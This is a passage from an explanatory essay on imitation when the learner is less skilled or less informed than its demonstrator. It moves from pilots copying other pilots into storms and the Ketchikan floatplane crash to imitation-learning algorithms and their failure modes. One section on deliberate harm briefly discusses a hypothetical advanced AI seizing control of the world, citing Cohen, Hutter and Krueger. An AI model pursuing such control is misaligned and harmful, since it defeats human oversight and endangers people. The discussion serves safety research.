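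West's *The "Barn Door" Effect* describes the same pattern in 20 thunderstorm cases at Atlanta in 2009. In one of them, crews kept landing through or near extreme storms for more than 38 minutes. West also reports that once one crew refused, all those behind it refused too. This is more informative than the observation that crews continue until one refuses, which is true by definition. The later crews may have copied the refusal or judged for themselves that the storm had become too dangerous.

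Following another plane in to land during a thunderstorm can be risky even when both crews are equally skilled and the first had no special knowledge of the weather. Thunderstorms can grow quickly, so the storm may have changed since the first plane landed safely ten minutes earlier.

### Flight hours and the "killing zone"

The best-known claim about inexperienced pilots is that they are in most danger between 50 and 350 flight hours. Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, made this claim in his 2001 book *The Killing Zone*. General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026) reports that the third edition repeats the claim based on 40 years of accident data. According to the publisher's page, ASA's *The Killing Zone*, the analysis extends to 2023 and now covers nonfatal as well as fatal accidents in general aviation (roughly all civil flying except airlines and charter).

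To find the most dangerous stage of a pilot's career, we need to know how much pilots fly at each stage as well as how many accidents they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots with 50 to 350 hours of experience fly a total of a million hours a year and have 60 accidents, while pilots with 350 to 650 hours of experience fly half a million and have 40. The first group has more accidents, but the second has the higher rate, at 8 per 100,000 hours compared with 6.

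Nobody collects that figure directly in the United States. The unsigned website *The headline analysis* points out that the official activity survey samples aircraft, not pilots. Even the total number of flight hours is doubtful. GAO, the US government's audit office, judged that the data were too weak to assess general aviation safety with confidence.

William Knecht reanalyzed the claim for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2012) fitted curves to eight samples of accident records from 1983 to 2011, mainly to show that a curve could describe such data. The curves described how accidents were distributed, so they had the same problem as accident counts. *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2015) examined accident rates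 instead and concluded that the rate doesn't change in a straight line as flight hours increase. According to *The headline analysis*, studies that modeled the missing exposure found that the period of raised risk is real but lasts well beyond 350 hours.

Inexperience probably raises the accident rate, but 350 hours is a poor guide to when the danger ends. Even a perfect curve of accident rate against flight hours would reflect both a pilot's skill and the kind of flying the pilot does. In GAO's figures, corporate flights made up about 14% of general aviation hours but only 1% of fatal accidents, so their fatal accident rate was about a sixteenth of the rate for the rest of general aviation. Corporate pilots are usually professionals, but they also tend to have better aircraft and use better airports.

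*In-Flight Decision-Making by General Aviation Pilots Operating in Areas of Extreme Thunderstorms* (Boyd, 2017) cites one study in which pilots with more flight hours were more likely to fly from clear air into bad weather, and another in which greater experience was a risk factor for a fatal accident. Pilots may attempt harder trips as they gain experience, as new drivers do when they become more confident. If so, beginners see experienced pilots make many flights that beginners should not attempt.

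### Light aircraft near thunderstorms

Boyd's own study measured how close light aircraft come to extreme thunderstorms, which the FAA advises pilots to avoid by at least 20 miles. Between November 2016 and June 2017, Boyd used a flight-tracking website to find light aircraft whose planned route crossed an extreme storm, and compared their positions with radar images. To allow for radar delays, Boyd counted an aircraft as too close only if it came within 10 nautical miles of the storm on the way or was within 14 nautical miles of it when landing.

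Of 112 aircraft en route, 77 (69%) came too close to a storm. (The abstract gives 77%, apparently a slip for the number of aircraft.) Of the 45 that landed, 42 (93%) did so with a storm too close to the airport. That rate is less surprising given that Boyd had selected arrivals with an extreme storm near the destination. The more telling figure is that only 9 of the original 54 arrivals diverted to another airport.

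Flying at the same distance from a storm can be more dangerous for private pilots than for an airline crew. Unlike airliners, light aircraft aren't required to carry weather radar. Many can receive radar images by data link, but the images are several minutes old, so they are better for planning a detour than for finding a path between storm cells. Large airports in stormy regions often have equipment that detects sudden changes in the wind, but small airports usually don't. When a private pilot sees an airliner land ahead of a storm, its crew may therefore have better information about the storm than the private pilot does.

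Thunderstorm accidents in light aircraft are also unusually deadly. Boyd found 141 in the United States from 1996 to 2014, and 71% were fatal, compared with 14% to 23% of other general aviation accidents. The rate of thunderstorm accidents did not change significantly over the period.

Boyd did not record whether another aircraft had gone ahead, so the study cannot show that anyone was copying. Boyd also did not record the pilots' flight hours. The data leave out pilots who looked at the forecast and stayed at home, so the pilots in the study look more reckless than private pilots as a whole. Boyd suggests that some pilots do not know how far turbulence can spread from a visible storm, while others misread their weather displays or accept more risk.

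### A crash near Ketchikan

On June 25, 2015, a floatplane carrying cruise-ship passengers on a sightseeing tour hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3 N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017) found that the pilot had tried to copy more experienced pilots.

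The airplane was the third of four that the company sent back from a fjord about five minutes apart. The flights were running late, and the passengers had to be on their ship by 12:30. Pilots could fly over land, which took about 25 minutes, or over water, which took about 30. The water route was generally safer in poor weather because a pilot could stay low beneath the cloud and land if necessary. The first pilot took the land route. The second saw low cloud in the valley ahead and took the water route. The third took the land route and flew into cloud.

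The usual path passed two mountains that looked almost the same and then turned west. The pilot turned after the first. The airplane was high enough for the usual path, but the early turn put it on course for the second mountain, and it hit the slope at about 1,600 feet.

This pilot had about 4,070 flight hours, including about 1,200 in Alaska, and was qualified to fly by instruments. But he had flown tours in that part of Alaska for less than two months. NTSB investigators concluded that low visibility, an unusually low viewpoint and lack of local experience had made the landmarks harder for him to recognize. The difference between him and his colleagues was therefore largely in how well they knew the area. Someone who knew the valley well might have recognized the mountain from the same gray slope.

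The weather was also changing. The first pilot had crossed the area 5 to 10 minutes earlier and found rain but good visibility. The fourth pilot had intended to take the water route, but changed his mind after listening to the radio and looking at the valley. He followed a few miles behind the third airplane and got through, although visibility was less than two miles and cloud covered the mountains.

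The investigators found that schedule pressure and the third pilot's attempt to emulate the more experienced pilots he was following had influenced his choice of route. They inferred this from that flight and his earlier ones, because the airplane had no cockpit recorder. They also blamed the company, whose president had flown a tour in weather below the legal limits that morning. The pilot did not always follow others. On his first trip of the day, he had left first and taken the short route, while two colleagues chose the route over water. Two other pilots said they had warned him about dangerous downdrafts a few days or weeks earlier. They said he ignored the warning after a friend told him by radio that conditions were fine, and that his floats then hit trees.

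We can't tell from one crash how often pilots die from copying others, and the NTSB's account is consistent with several causes. Still, the crash is unusually direct evidence that an experienced person who lacks only local knowledge can misjudge whose example is safe to follow.

### Personal minimums

The FAA encourages pilots to set their own weather limits, called personal minimums, which are stricter than the law requires. Pilots start with the legal limits for the flight, then review their own qualifications, training and recent flying. Their baseline is the worst cloud, visibility and wind they have recently handled comfortably. They tighten it when they are tired, in an unfamiliar airplane, going somewhere new or under pressure to arrive. They should set these limits before the flight and not relax them on the day.

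According to the NTSB's account of the Alaskan crash, the basic legal minimum for low daytime flight by eye in uncontrolled airspace is one mile of visibility, clear of cloud. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a private pilot has recently been comfortable with a cloud base of 2,500 feet, visibility of 5 miles and a crosswind of 12 knots. Today the pilot plans to fly a rented airplane of an unfamiliar type to an unfamiliar airport, so the pilot raises the minimums to 3,500 feet and 6 miles and lowers the crosswind limit to 7 knots. If the forecast is for cloud at 3,000 feet, the pilot stays on the ground, even if the flight is legal and three other airplanes have just left.

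Like graduated licensing, this keeps people out of conditions that are too hard for them, but here the pilots judge for themselves what is too hard. Pilots can feel comfortable in conditions beyond their skill, and one who once got away with flying under very low cloud may wrongly treat it as a safe baseline. According to the NTSB, the Ketchikan pilot had shown difficulty judging how much weather risk to accept, and the company's training was not enough to counteract the influence of his peers. The board recommended training pilots to use more objective tests, such as whether they can see specific landmarks from a given point before going on. It also called for stricter weather limits for every tour operator in the area, so that no company could gain business by flying in worse weather than its rivals.

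It is unclear whether personal minimums reduce accidents. Pilots who write them down are probably more careful to begin with, so a fair test would have to assign the training at random, as the Maryland skid study did. It would also need a very large number of pilots if it measured fatal accidents. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate, 10,000 pilots who each flew 50 hours in a year would have only three or four fatal accidents. A more practical trial would measure how often pilots cancel or turn back, and whether they still do so when the airplane ahead keeps going.

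## Choosing what to copy when the learner has less skill

A private pilot who keeps to personal minimums shares an airline captain's aim of arriving safely, but does not copy the captain's decision to take off. People who train machines also have to choose what the learner should take from the demonstrator. The learner can copy the demonstrator's actions, pursue the demonstrator's goals in its own way, or choose actions by their cost-to-go, the total future cost expected after an action. That cost depends on who acts from then on, so the trainer has to decide whether to calculate it for the demonstrator or the learner. All these choices lead to much the same behavior when the two are equally skilled, but some are dangerous when the learner is less skilled.

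### Copying actions

Behavior cloning trains the learner only on situations the demonstrator encountered. One mistake can take the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has had no training and is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) discuss this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. In some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T.

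For example, suppose a learner slips once in 1,000 steps on average, and any slip leaves it off course for the rest of the task. It would spend an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task, and about 370 in a 1,000-step task. If someone corrected it after every slip, those averages would fall to 0.1 and 1 step.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The trainer first trains the learner on ordinary demonstrations, then lets it act and records the situations it reaches. The demonstrator labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The trainer adds these labeled situations to the data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process.

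One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve as it saw more of them, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each of which added about one lap of data, the learner never fell off. In a Super Mario game, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Learners trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free.

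With DAgger, the bound on excess cost over T steps becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to future cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterward. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small. But a skid that the demonstrator could correct then counts as a minor mistake, even if the learner cannot correct it. The learner's failure to correct it appears as further disagreements, so ε stays high for a clumsy learner however long it trains.

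DAgger also treats all disagreements alike. Ross and Bagnell describe how this could go wrong beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator chooses to go straight on, which is easy to imitate. On a trip with 100 decisions, a learner that stays on the road but disagrees with the demonstrator 10 times scores worse than one that drives off the cliff at the first decision and agrees for the other 99. The bound still holds because u is enormous here, but DAgger does not use u to choose between the two learners.

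### When the learner cannot match the demonstrator

Compounding errors can be avoided. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), behavior cloning that maximizes log-probabilities has no fundamental problem with long tasks if one of the policies available to the learner matches the demonstrator's.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They used reinforcement learning to make small models better at number puzzles and math problems, then trained the original models to copy the improved ones. The students matched their teachers by copying a fixed set of answers. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, did not improve accuracy or speed up training. But when a student copied a much stronger model, it fell well short of that model. A teacher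 built from the student's own base model probably also writes much like the student, so the comparison does not fully separate differences in ability from differences in style.

A capability gap is often a case of misspecification, where no policy available to the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. A clumsy driver can intend to steer exactly as an expert does, but their own error affects every steering action.

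Errors can compound again under misspecification, when none of the policies the learner can choose from matches the demonstrator's. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the learner's whole sequences of actions with the demonstrator's using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In some problems the learner could choose a policy within a distance of ε², but behavior cloning picks one whose distance grows in proportion to ε² times the number of steps. They prove that any method that adds up losses step by step can have this problem, even if the learner interacts with the demonstrator. Methods that compare whole sequences can avoid it, but are impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better,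 even for a simple class of models.

Even if a trainer could find the available policy closest to the demonstrator's, it might be a bad one. Christiano's block-stacking robot shows this in a single step. The human knocks the blocks over in 5% of trials and never stacks them slowly, which is the only way the robot can succeed. A common measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(robot ‖ human) = Σ P(outcome for robot) × ln[ P(outcome for robot) / P(outcome for human) ].

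If the robot always knocks the blocks over, the sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks them slowly, which the human never does, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The robot therefore matches the human most closely by knocking the blocks over every time.

Behavior cloning in effect minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(human ‖ robot). This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human sometimes succeeds fast and the robot never can. If the trainer excludes the fast successes, only collapses are left to copy.

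The robot still fails nearly always if the human occasionally stacks slowly. Suppose the human does so once in 1,000 trials. The robot's closest match, whichever direction the divergence is measured in, keeps the human's proportions among the outcomes the robot can produce. That means 50 collapses for every slow success, so the robot fails 98% of the time. In the original example, Hellinger distance also favors constant failure. Total variation distance, another common measure, is 0.95 for any robot that fails in at least 5% of trials, so constant failure scores the same as a 5% failure rate.

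Zhang and colleagues prove a related result about tasks with a single choice. If a demonstrator rarely does the things that the learner could do well, recordings may contain too little to learn from. Having the demonstrator score the learner's own attempts can help, provided that the scores agree with the true reward on everything the learner can do. The block-stacking task doesn't meet this condition if the score is based on how likely the human is to do the same thing, because the human is more likely to drop the blocks than to stack them slowly, and the robot can do both.

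### Deliberate harm and accidents

A robot that always knocks the blocks over still counts as a copier that "never does anything you wouldn't do." Christiano notes in his Arbital essay that we don't even want that guarantee in such a case, because it rules out stacking the blocks slowly.

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation against a different worry, that an advanced AI might take control of the world and cause or allow human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A learner that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. They expect an advanced imitation learner to imitate humans well, so they conclude that it would probably do neither.

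Krueger's 2019 essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a model trained to copy human decisions should learn to plan somewhat as humans do, but probably not exactly. If humans plan only a certain distance ahead, for example, the model might learn to plan without that limit and so pursue its ends in dangerous ways. Cohen and Hutter reject this argument. They reply that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from an attempt to take over the world, so a learner trained on a wide range of human behavior should learn the difference.

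Their reply depends on the learner being good at imitation, and the block-stacking robot is not. That may not undermine their conclusion about extinction, since a learner too weak to imitate people well is probably also too weak to overpower them. But a learner needs no plan and very little ability to cause an accident. Krueger allows that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, which is reasonable for a robot with blocks but not for a car on a cliff road. Copying can protect against deliberate harm because the demonstrator provides no examples of it, but it doesn't offer the same protection against accidents, which the learner can have while trying to do exactly what the demonstrator did.

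### Copying the demonstrator's cost-to-go

To avoid teaching a car to drive off a cliff, a trainer can weigh each mistake by its consequences. Ross and Bagnell's method for this is AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. In each round of training:

1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen moment. (In the first round, the demonstrator does this part.)
2. It tries some action.
3. The demonstrator takes over and finishes the task, and the trainer records the total cost from the moment of that action.
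4. The trainer adds the result to all earlier data and trains a new policy to choose actions with low expected cost.

With AggreVaTe, driving off the cliff produces a huge recorded cost because even an expert cannot rescue a falling car. The learner therefore learns to avoid the cliff, even if the expert's actions during the fall are easy to imitate. The method is slow because each trip provides only one example, whereas DAgger can collect a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with DAgger and refining the result with AggreVaTe.

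Write J for the total expected cost of a task. With enough data and rounds of training, Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T ε_class.

ε_class is the lowest average error that any policy available to the learner achieves over the situations reached in training. The error in each situation is how much worse the policy's choice is than the best action, assuming that the demonstrator finishes the task either way. If the learner has a policy whose choices are nearly as good as the best action everywhere, ε_class is small and the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator.

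However, the learner will eventually have to finish the task without the demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell themselves illustrate this problem with two roads to the same destination. Only the demonstrator can safely drive the short road, which is narrow with a cliff on either side, but anyone can safely drive the long one.

The numbers in this example are invented. The narrow road takes 10 minutes, and the chance of a crash is 0.01% for the demonstrator and 5% for the learner. The long road takes 15 minutes. The learner's chance of a crash there is 0.1%, and we assume the demonstrator never crashes there. We count a crash as equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes.

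| Turn at the fork | Expected cost if the demonstrator drives on | Expected cost if the learner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow road | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Long road | 15 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

AggreVaTe compares the roads using the middle column, where the narrow road is 4.9 minutes better, so it sends the learner along the cliff. The learner crashes there on one trip in 20. The comparison should use the last column, where the narrow road is 44 minutes worse.

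This doesn't violate the bound, but the bound gives no protection. The proof divides the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's total costs among the learner's decisions. Each decision contributes the extra cost that would result if the demonstrator took over afterward. The learner's turn onto the narrow road contributes nothing, because the demonstrator would make the same turn. The learner's driving on that road contributes the whole difference of 49.9 minutes. None of its policies can do better there, so T ε_class is 49.9, and the bound on the learner's cost is 10.1 + 49.9 = 60, which is exactly what its cost is.

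A policy of turning onto the long road does not have a lower ε_class, because the training data consist of situations on the narrow road. The calculation therefore includes the learner's 49.9 minutes of bad driving there, even though the policy would never go there, and adds 4.9 minutes for the turn. If the learner starts out on the long road, the data come from that road instead, but turning onto the narrow road still looks 4.9 minutes better, so the next round of training sends the learner to the cliff.

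The demonstrator's cost-to-go misleads the learner only when the difference in skill changes which action is best. If the learner's chance of crashing on the narrow road were below 0.6%, that road would be the better choice for the learner too, even if the learner crashed there almost 60 times as often as the demonstrator.

### Why better algorithms are not enough

A better algorithm can't always fix this. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a result that Jia and colleagues proved in 2024. It concerns tasks with H decisions, each between two actions, where the learner must choose from a set of up to 2^H policies (more than a billion when H is 30) that does not include the demonstrator's. For some of these tasks, any algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies,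 even if each query returns the demonstrator's exact cost-to-go or the result of trying an action in a simulator.

Even exact knowledge of a demonstrator's cost-to-go can be useless to a less capable learner. If the demonstrator can finish well from almost anywhere, its cost-to-go is about the same after every action, so it doesn't show which of the learner's own policies would work. The learner may have to try them almost one by one.

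The obstacle in this result is the number of queries or trials, not a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe an algorithm that needs relatively few demonstrations, but it must compare every pair of available policies, which is not feasible for neural networks.

The hardness result is a worst case, and real tasks usually have more structure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues identify one kind that is enough. At each point along the demonstrator's path, they compare the largest improvement that any action could make to the learner's current policy with the largest improvement that an available policy could make. They average the shortfall over the path, and ε_Π is the largest such average for any current policy and any reward function under consideration. They show that their algorithm, GUITAR, falls short of the demonstrator by at most Hε_Π, plus terms that shrink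 with more training. If ε_Π stays small, the loss grows in proportion to the task length H rather than its square.

The learner therefore does not have to match the demonstrator's actions, as long as it has substitutes that work about as well. A robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball might still manage a layup. But on the cliff road, the demonstrator's path runs along the cliff, where the learner has no good substitute for steady steering.

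The learner also needs to practice from situations it can reach. To save time, algorithms of this kind often start the learner partway through a demonstration, but a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that starting from situations reached by weaker policies can help if the learner can carry out those policies. Recordings of a mediocre robot of the same build may therefore be more useful than extra recordings of an expert. In simulated tasks, including a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, learners did better when they started from situations they could reach.

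### Inferring the goal

A learner that is given the goal can plan around its own abilities. In the two-road example, if it is told how bad each outcome is and how likely it is to crash, it takes the long road. Often, though, the trainer has only demonstrations and must infer the goal from them. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for rewards that would explain the demonstrator's behavior, then trains the learner to earn them.

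One demonstration may be consistent with very different goals. In the two-road example, the demonstrator would choose the narrow road if a crash were no worse than a 50,000-minute delay. The learner should choose it only if a crash is less bad than a delay of about 102 minutes. The demonstrator's choice therefore does not show which road the learner should take.

The result is worse if the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is as clumsy as the learner. An agent with a 5% chance of crashing would take the narrow road only if it considered a crash less bad than a 102-minute delay, so the algorithm would infer that preference and send the learner along the cliff. To infer the right goal, the algorithm needs a good estimate of the demonstrator's skill, or it must be told how bad a crash is.

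Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes another way the inference can fail. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method alternates between finding a rule that separates the human's behavior from the learner's and training the learner to satisfy that rule. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The rule may become "whoever collects a star is human." The learner then tries to get stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

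Christiano's solution is for the human to adapt the demonstration to the learner. The human works out what distinguishes their behavior from the learner's, in this case using the stars, and tries to score well without it. In the two-road example, the demonstrator would deliberately take the long road. Imitating the learner can be difficult when it moves very differently from a person, although Christiano suggests that AI tools could help.

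The human can also operate the learner's own body by remote control, so that the demonstrations reflect its physical limits. But Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that even two robots of the same model can differ because of wear and manufacturing faults.

Learning a demonstrator's goals also gives up some of the protection that copying provides. The learner may maximize the inferred reward in ways no demonstrator would, and some of these could be harmful if the inference is wrong. Christiano regards maximization as a sensible response to the failures of mimicry, but would still like to avoid some of the problems maximization brings.

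### Feasibility tests and repair

In implicit imitation, a method developed by Price and Boutilier, the learner knows its own rewards and watches where a more experienced agent goes. It uses these observations to estimate how valuable each situation is. In one simulated maze, both agents had the same abilities, and a shortcut ran between squares that sent the agent back to the start. Learners on their own therefore settled for a longer route. A learner that had watched an expert take the shortcut used it too, and reached the goal almost twice as often.

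If the expert can make a move that the learner cannot, the learner overestimates the value of the place where the expert made it. It may keep returning there to try a move it will never manage. Price and Boutilier's solution is a feasibility test, in which the learner compares the results of its own actions in a place with those it saw the expert get. If the results of every one of its actions differ from the expert's by more than chance would explain, the learner stops relying on the expert's example there.

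In one experiment, the expert could move north, south, east and west, while the learner could move only north, south and diagonally. A learner with the feasibility test soon reached the goal as often as its moves allowed. Without the test, the learner often got stuck and in the long run did worse than one that had never seen the expert.

The test can also make the learner give up too soon, so Price and Boutilier added a repair step. When the learner cannot copy a move, it searches nearby for a short series of its own moves that rejoins the expert's path. They tried this on a river three steps wide, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in the water and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the other side. The learner without repair classed the crossing as impossible to copy and stayed away from the river. The learner with repair took penalties in the water for a while, then found a way across.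 A learner without an expert to watch found the goal only once in ten runs.

That kind of exploration is fine in a river, where each step loses a fifth of a point, but not on a cliff. Price and Boutilier's test assumes that the learner can copy the expert until there is enough evidence that it cannot. On the narrow road, that evidence consists of crashes. A learner that crashes on 5% of trips would take 20 trips on average to have its first crash, and the test would need several crashes to detect a difference reliably. Where failure is serious, it makes more sense to assume that the learner cannot do what the expert does until there is evidence that it can.

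Newer methods estimate whether a robot could perform each demonstration and adjust the training data accordingly. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the robot's own movements. Demonstrations that the model reconstructs poorly are unlike anything the robot has done, so they have less influence on training. This could also reduce the influence of a useful movement that the robot can perform but has not yet tried.

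Other methods discard such demonstrations altogether, but *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) warns that this may leave too little data. Its method, FABCO, also gives people feedback on feasibility while they demonstrate so they can adapt their movements to the robot, much as Christiano proposed.

Filtering out every demonstration that the learner cannot perform can also backfire. For the block-stacking robot, this would leave only the collapses, so the trainer must also check that the remaining demonstrations show something worth copying. A feasibility score based on movement alone might not reveal the danger of the narrow road, because the learner drives it successfully 95% of the time.

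A trainer can instead set explicit limits on what the learner may do, such as a minimum distance from the edge. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives one reason to do so, which is that even safe demonstrations can be unsafe to copy when the learner and demonstrator differ in body, actuation or dynamics. The limit should suit the learner, so for the clumsy driver in the first worked example it would be about 1.1 m rather than the demonstrator's 0.6 m.

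### Scoring actions by the learner's own results

The most direct way to correct AggreVaTe's mistake is to let the learner finish the task. Ross and Bagnell describe a second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), that swaps the two agents' roles. The demonstrator acts until a random moment, then the learner tries an action and finishes alone. At the fork, the recorded costs would now be 60 for the narrow road and 16 for the long one, so the learner would take the long road. Ross and Bagnell suggest NRPI for cases where no policy available to the learner is as good as the demonstrator's.

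Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) combine the two approaches in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. They prove that if the demonstrator always finishes the task, training can appear to succeed while the learner is left with a policy it could greatly improve by changing a single decision. In their algorithm, LOLS, the learner acts up to the decision being evaluated, so it also learns to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Then the learner or the demonstrator, chosen at random, finishes the task. If the learner always finished, it would get no help from the demonstrator and would face an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder.

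In the two-road example, the long road has the lower average cost as long as the learner finishes more than about 10% of the trips. If each agent finishes half of them, the average cost is about 35 on the narrow road and 15.5 on the long one.

These figures assume the learner can already drive the long road well. If the demonstrator always takes the narrow road, the learner may have had no practice on the long one. If it would crash on 10% of its first trips there, its expected loss on the long road would be 115 minutes, and both NRPI and LOLS would select the narrow road. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for NRPI reflects this problem, since it weakens as the training situations differ more from those the learner's best policy would meet. The trainer therefore needs to arrange practice on the long road, even though the demonstrator never uses it.

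Practice is also dangerous, because the learner has to drive there, and sometimes crash, to find out that the narrow road takes it 60 minutes. Practicing in a simulator avoids the injuries, but the simulator has to reproduce the learner's errors accurately. On a real road, the learner would need a way to stop or hand back control before a crash. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), discussed later with testing, studies imitators that can stop.

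## Training when the demonstrator has more information

A learner may be able to do everything the demonstrator does and still come to harm because it doesn't know which action is right. Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. Opening one gains 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also look behind the doors first, which loses 1 point. The demonstrator already knows which door is safe, so it opens that one without looking. The learner sees it open each door about half the time. If the learner copies this, it picks a door at random and expects to score 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, whereas it would always score 9 if it looked first.

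The example simplifies one in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), where the agent can listen for a tiger behind the doors. The demonstrator never looks, because looking would lower its score and tell it only what it already knows. Even a million recordings would therefore contain no looks to copy. Walking away would score 0, which is also better than guessing, but the demonstrator never does that either.

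### Why the learner copies an average

The resulting loss is called the imitation gap. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the learner acquires the demonstrator's policy averaged over everything the learner cannot see. Let s be the full situation, which the demonstrator sees, and o the part that the learner sees. Many situations can share the same o. The demonstrator takes action a in situation s with probability π_T(a | s). Let π̄(a | o) be the average of these probabilities over all situations that share o, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

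The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ π_T(a | s) log π(a | o), summed over actions and averaged over situations. The student's policy π has to be the same in every situation that shares o, so its logarithm is the same in all of them, and we can average the teacher's probabilities first. The loss for observation o is then

−Σ π̄(a | o) log π(a | o) = H(π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π).

The student cannot change H(π̄), the entropy of the averaged policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two policies are identical. So the loss is lowest when π = π̄, if the student can represent that policy.

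In the two-door example, π̄ gives each door a probability of one half and looking a probability of zero. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A learner that looked first 99% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score about 8.5 points per trial, but its loss would be −ln 0.005, or about 5.3, so training would push it back toward guessing.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a lighthouse task. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and its goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only a few squares in each direction. The student's best policy is to pick a direction, walk until that end comes into view, and turn around if the goal isn't there. But in situations that look the same to the student, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to choose a direction at random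 at every step and wanders until it happens to see one of the ends.

Suppose each end is 20 squares from the start and the student can see one square each way. The teacher takes 20 steps. The student's best policy would take 39 on average, but the copied policy takes an average of 381. It moves at random until it can see an end, 19 squares from the start, which takes an average of 19² = 361 steps, and then it takes another 20 on average to finish.

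That calculation follows Weihs and colleagues in assuming that training covers all situations equally. Suppose instead that the recordings contain only the teacher's own walks, and that the student remembers its last move. The student then chooses its first step at random and keeps going the same way, because in the recordings a teacher that had just stepped right always had its goal on the right. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) call this dependence on the teacher's past actions the latching effect in *To Distill or Decide?*. The student soon reaches an end of the row, but half the time it is the wrong end, and no recording shows what to do there.

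### Why more data and more skill do not help

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the student's mismatch with the teacher into two parts. The first is the fitting error, the distance between the student's policy and π̄, which more data or a larger network can reduce. The second, which the paper calls the observation residual, is the distance between π̄ and what the teacher does in each situation. It stays the same however well the student fits. In the two-door example, it is ln 2 regardless of the number of recordings.

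A capability gap and an information gap need different remedies. The clumsy driver on the cliff road can practice steering or keep farther from the edge. A learner that doesn't know which door is safe gains nothing from practice at opening doors, but it could find out with a single look. Extra margin helps a learner that knows roughly where the danger is, like the driver who has to guess the position of the edge, but not one that doesn't know which side the cliff is on.

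A teacher with more information can therefore train a worse student. Weihs and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse task, training 25 students for each combination of teacher and student views. Students did nearly as well as their view allowed when the teacher had the same view. Widening the teacher's view even slightly made the students perform much worse, although the largest differences in view were not always the most harmful.

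Some information gaps do little or no harm. The learner loses nothing by guessing if the same action is best whatever the hidden fact is, and loses little if the wrong action is only slightly worse than the right one. For example, if the worse door still gained 8 points, guessing would average 9, the same as looking.

### Hidden causes in recordings

The trainer may not know that the recordings leave something out. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but the drivers were also reacting to the brake lights of the car in front, which are not visible from above. In a toy model with every quantity either 0 or 1, the human driver always earns a reward of 1. A learner that reproduces exactly how often the driver accelerated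 for each arrangement of cars earns 0.5 on average, no better than choosing at random.

They also work out when imitation can succeed, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It succeeds if the learner observes every direct cause of the demonstrator's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and something else in the diagram. This is when ordinary behavior cloning is justified.

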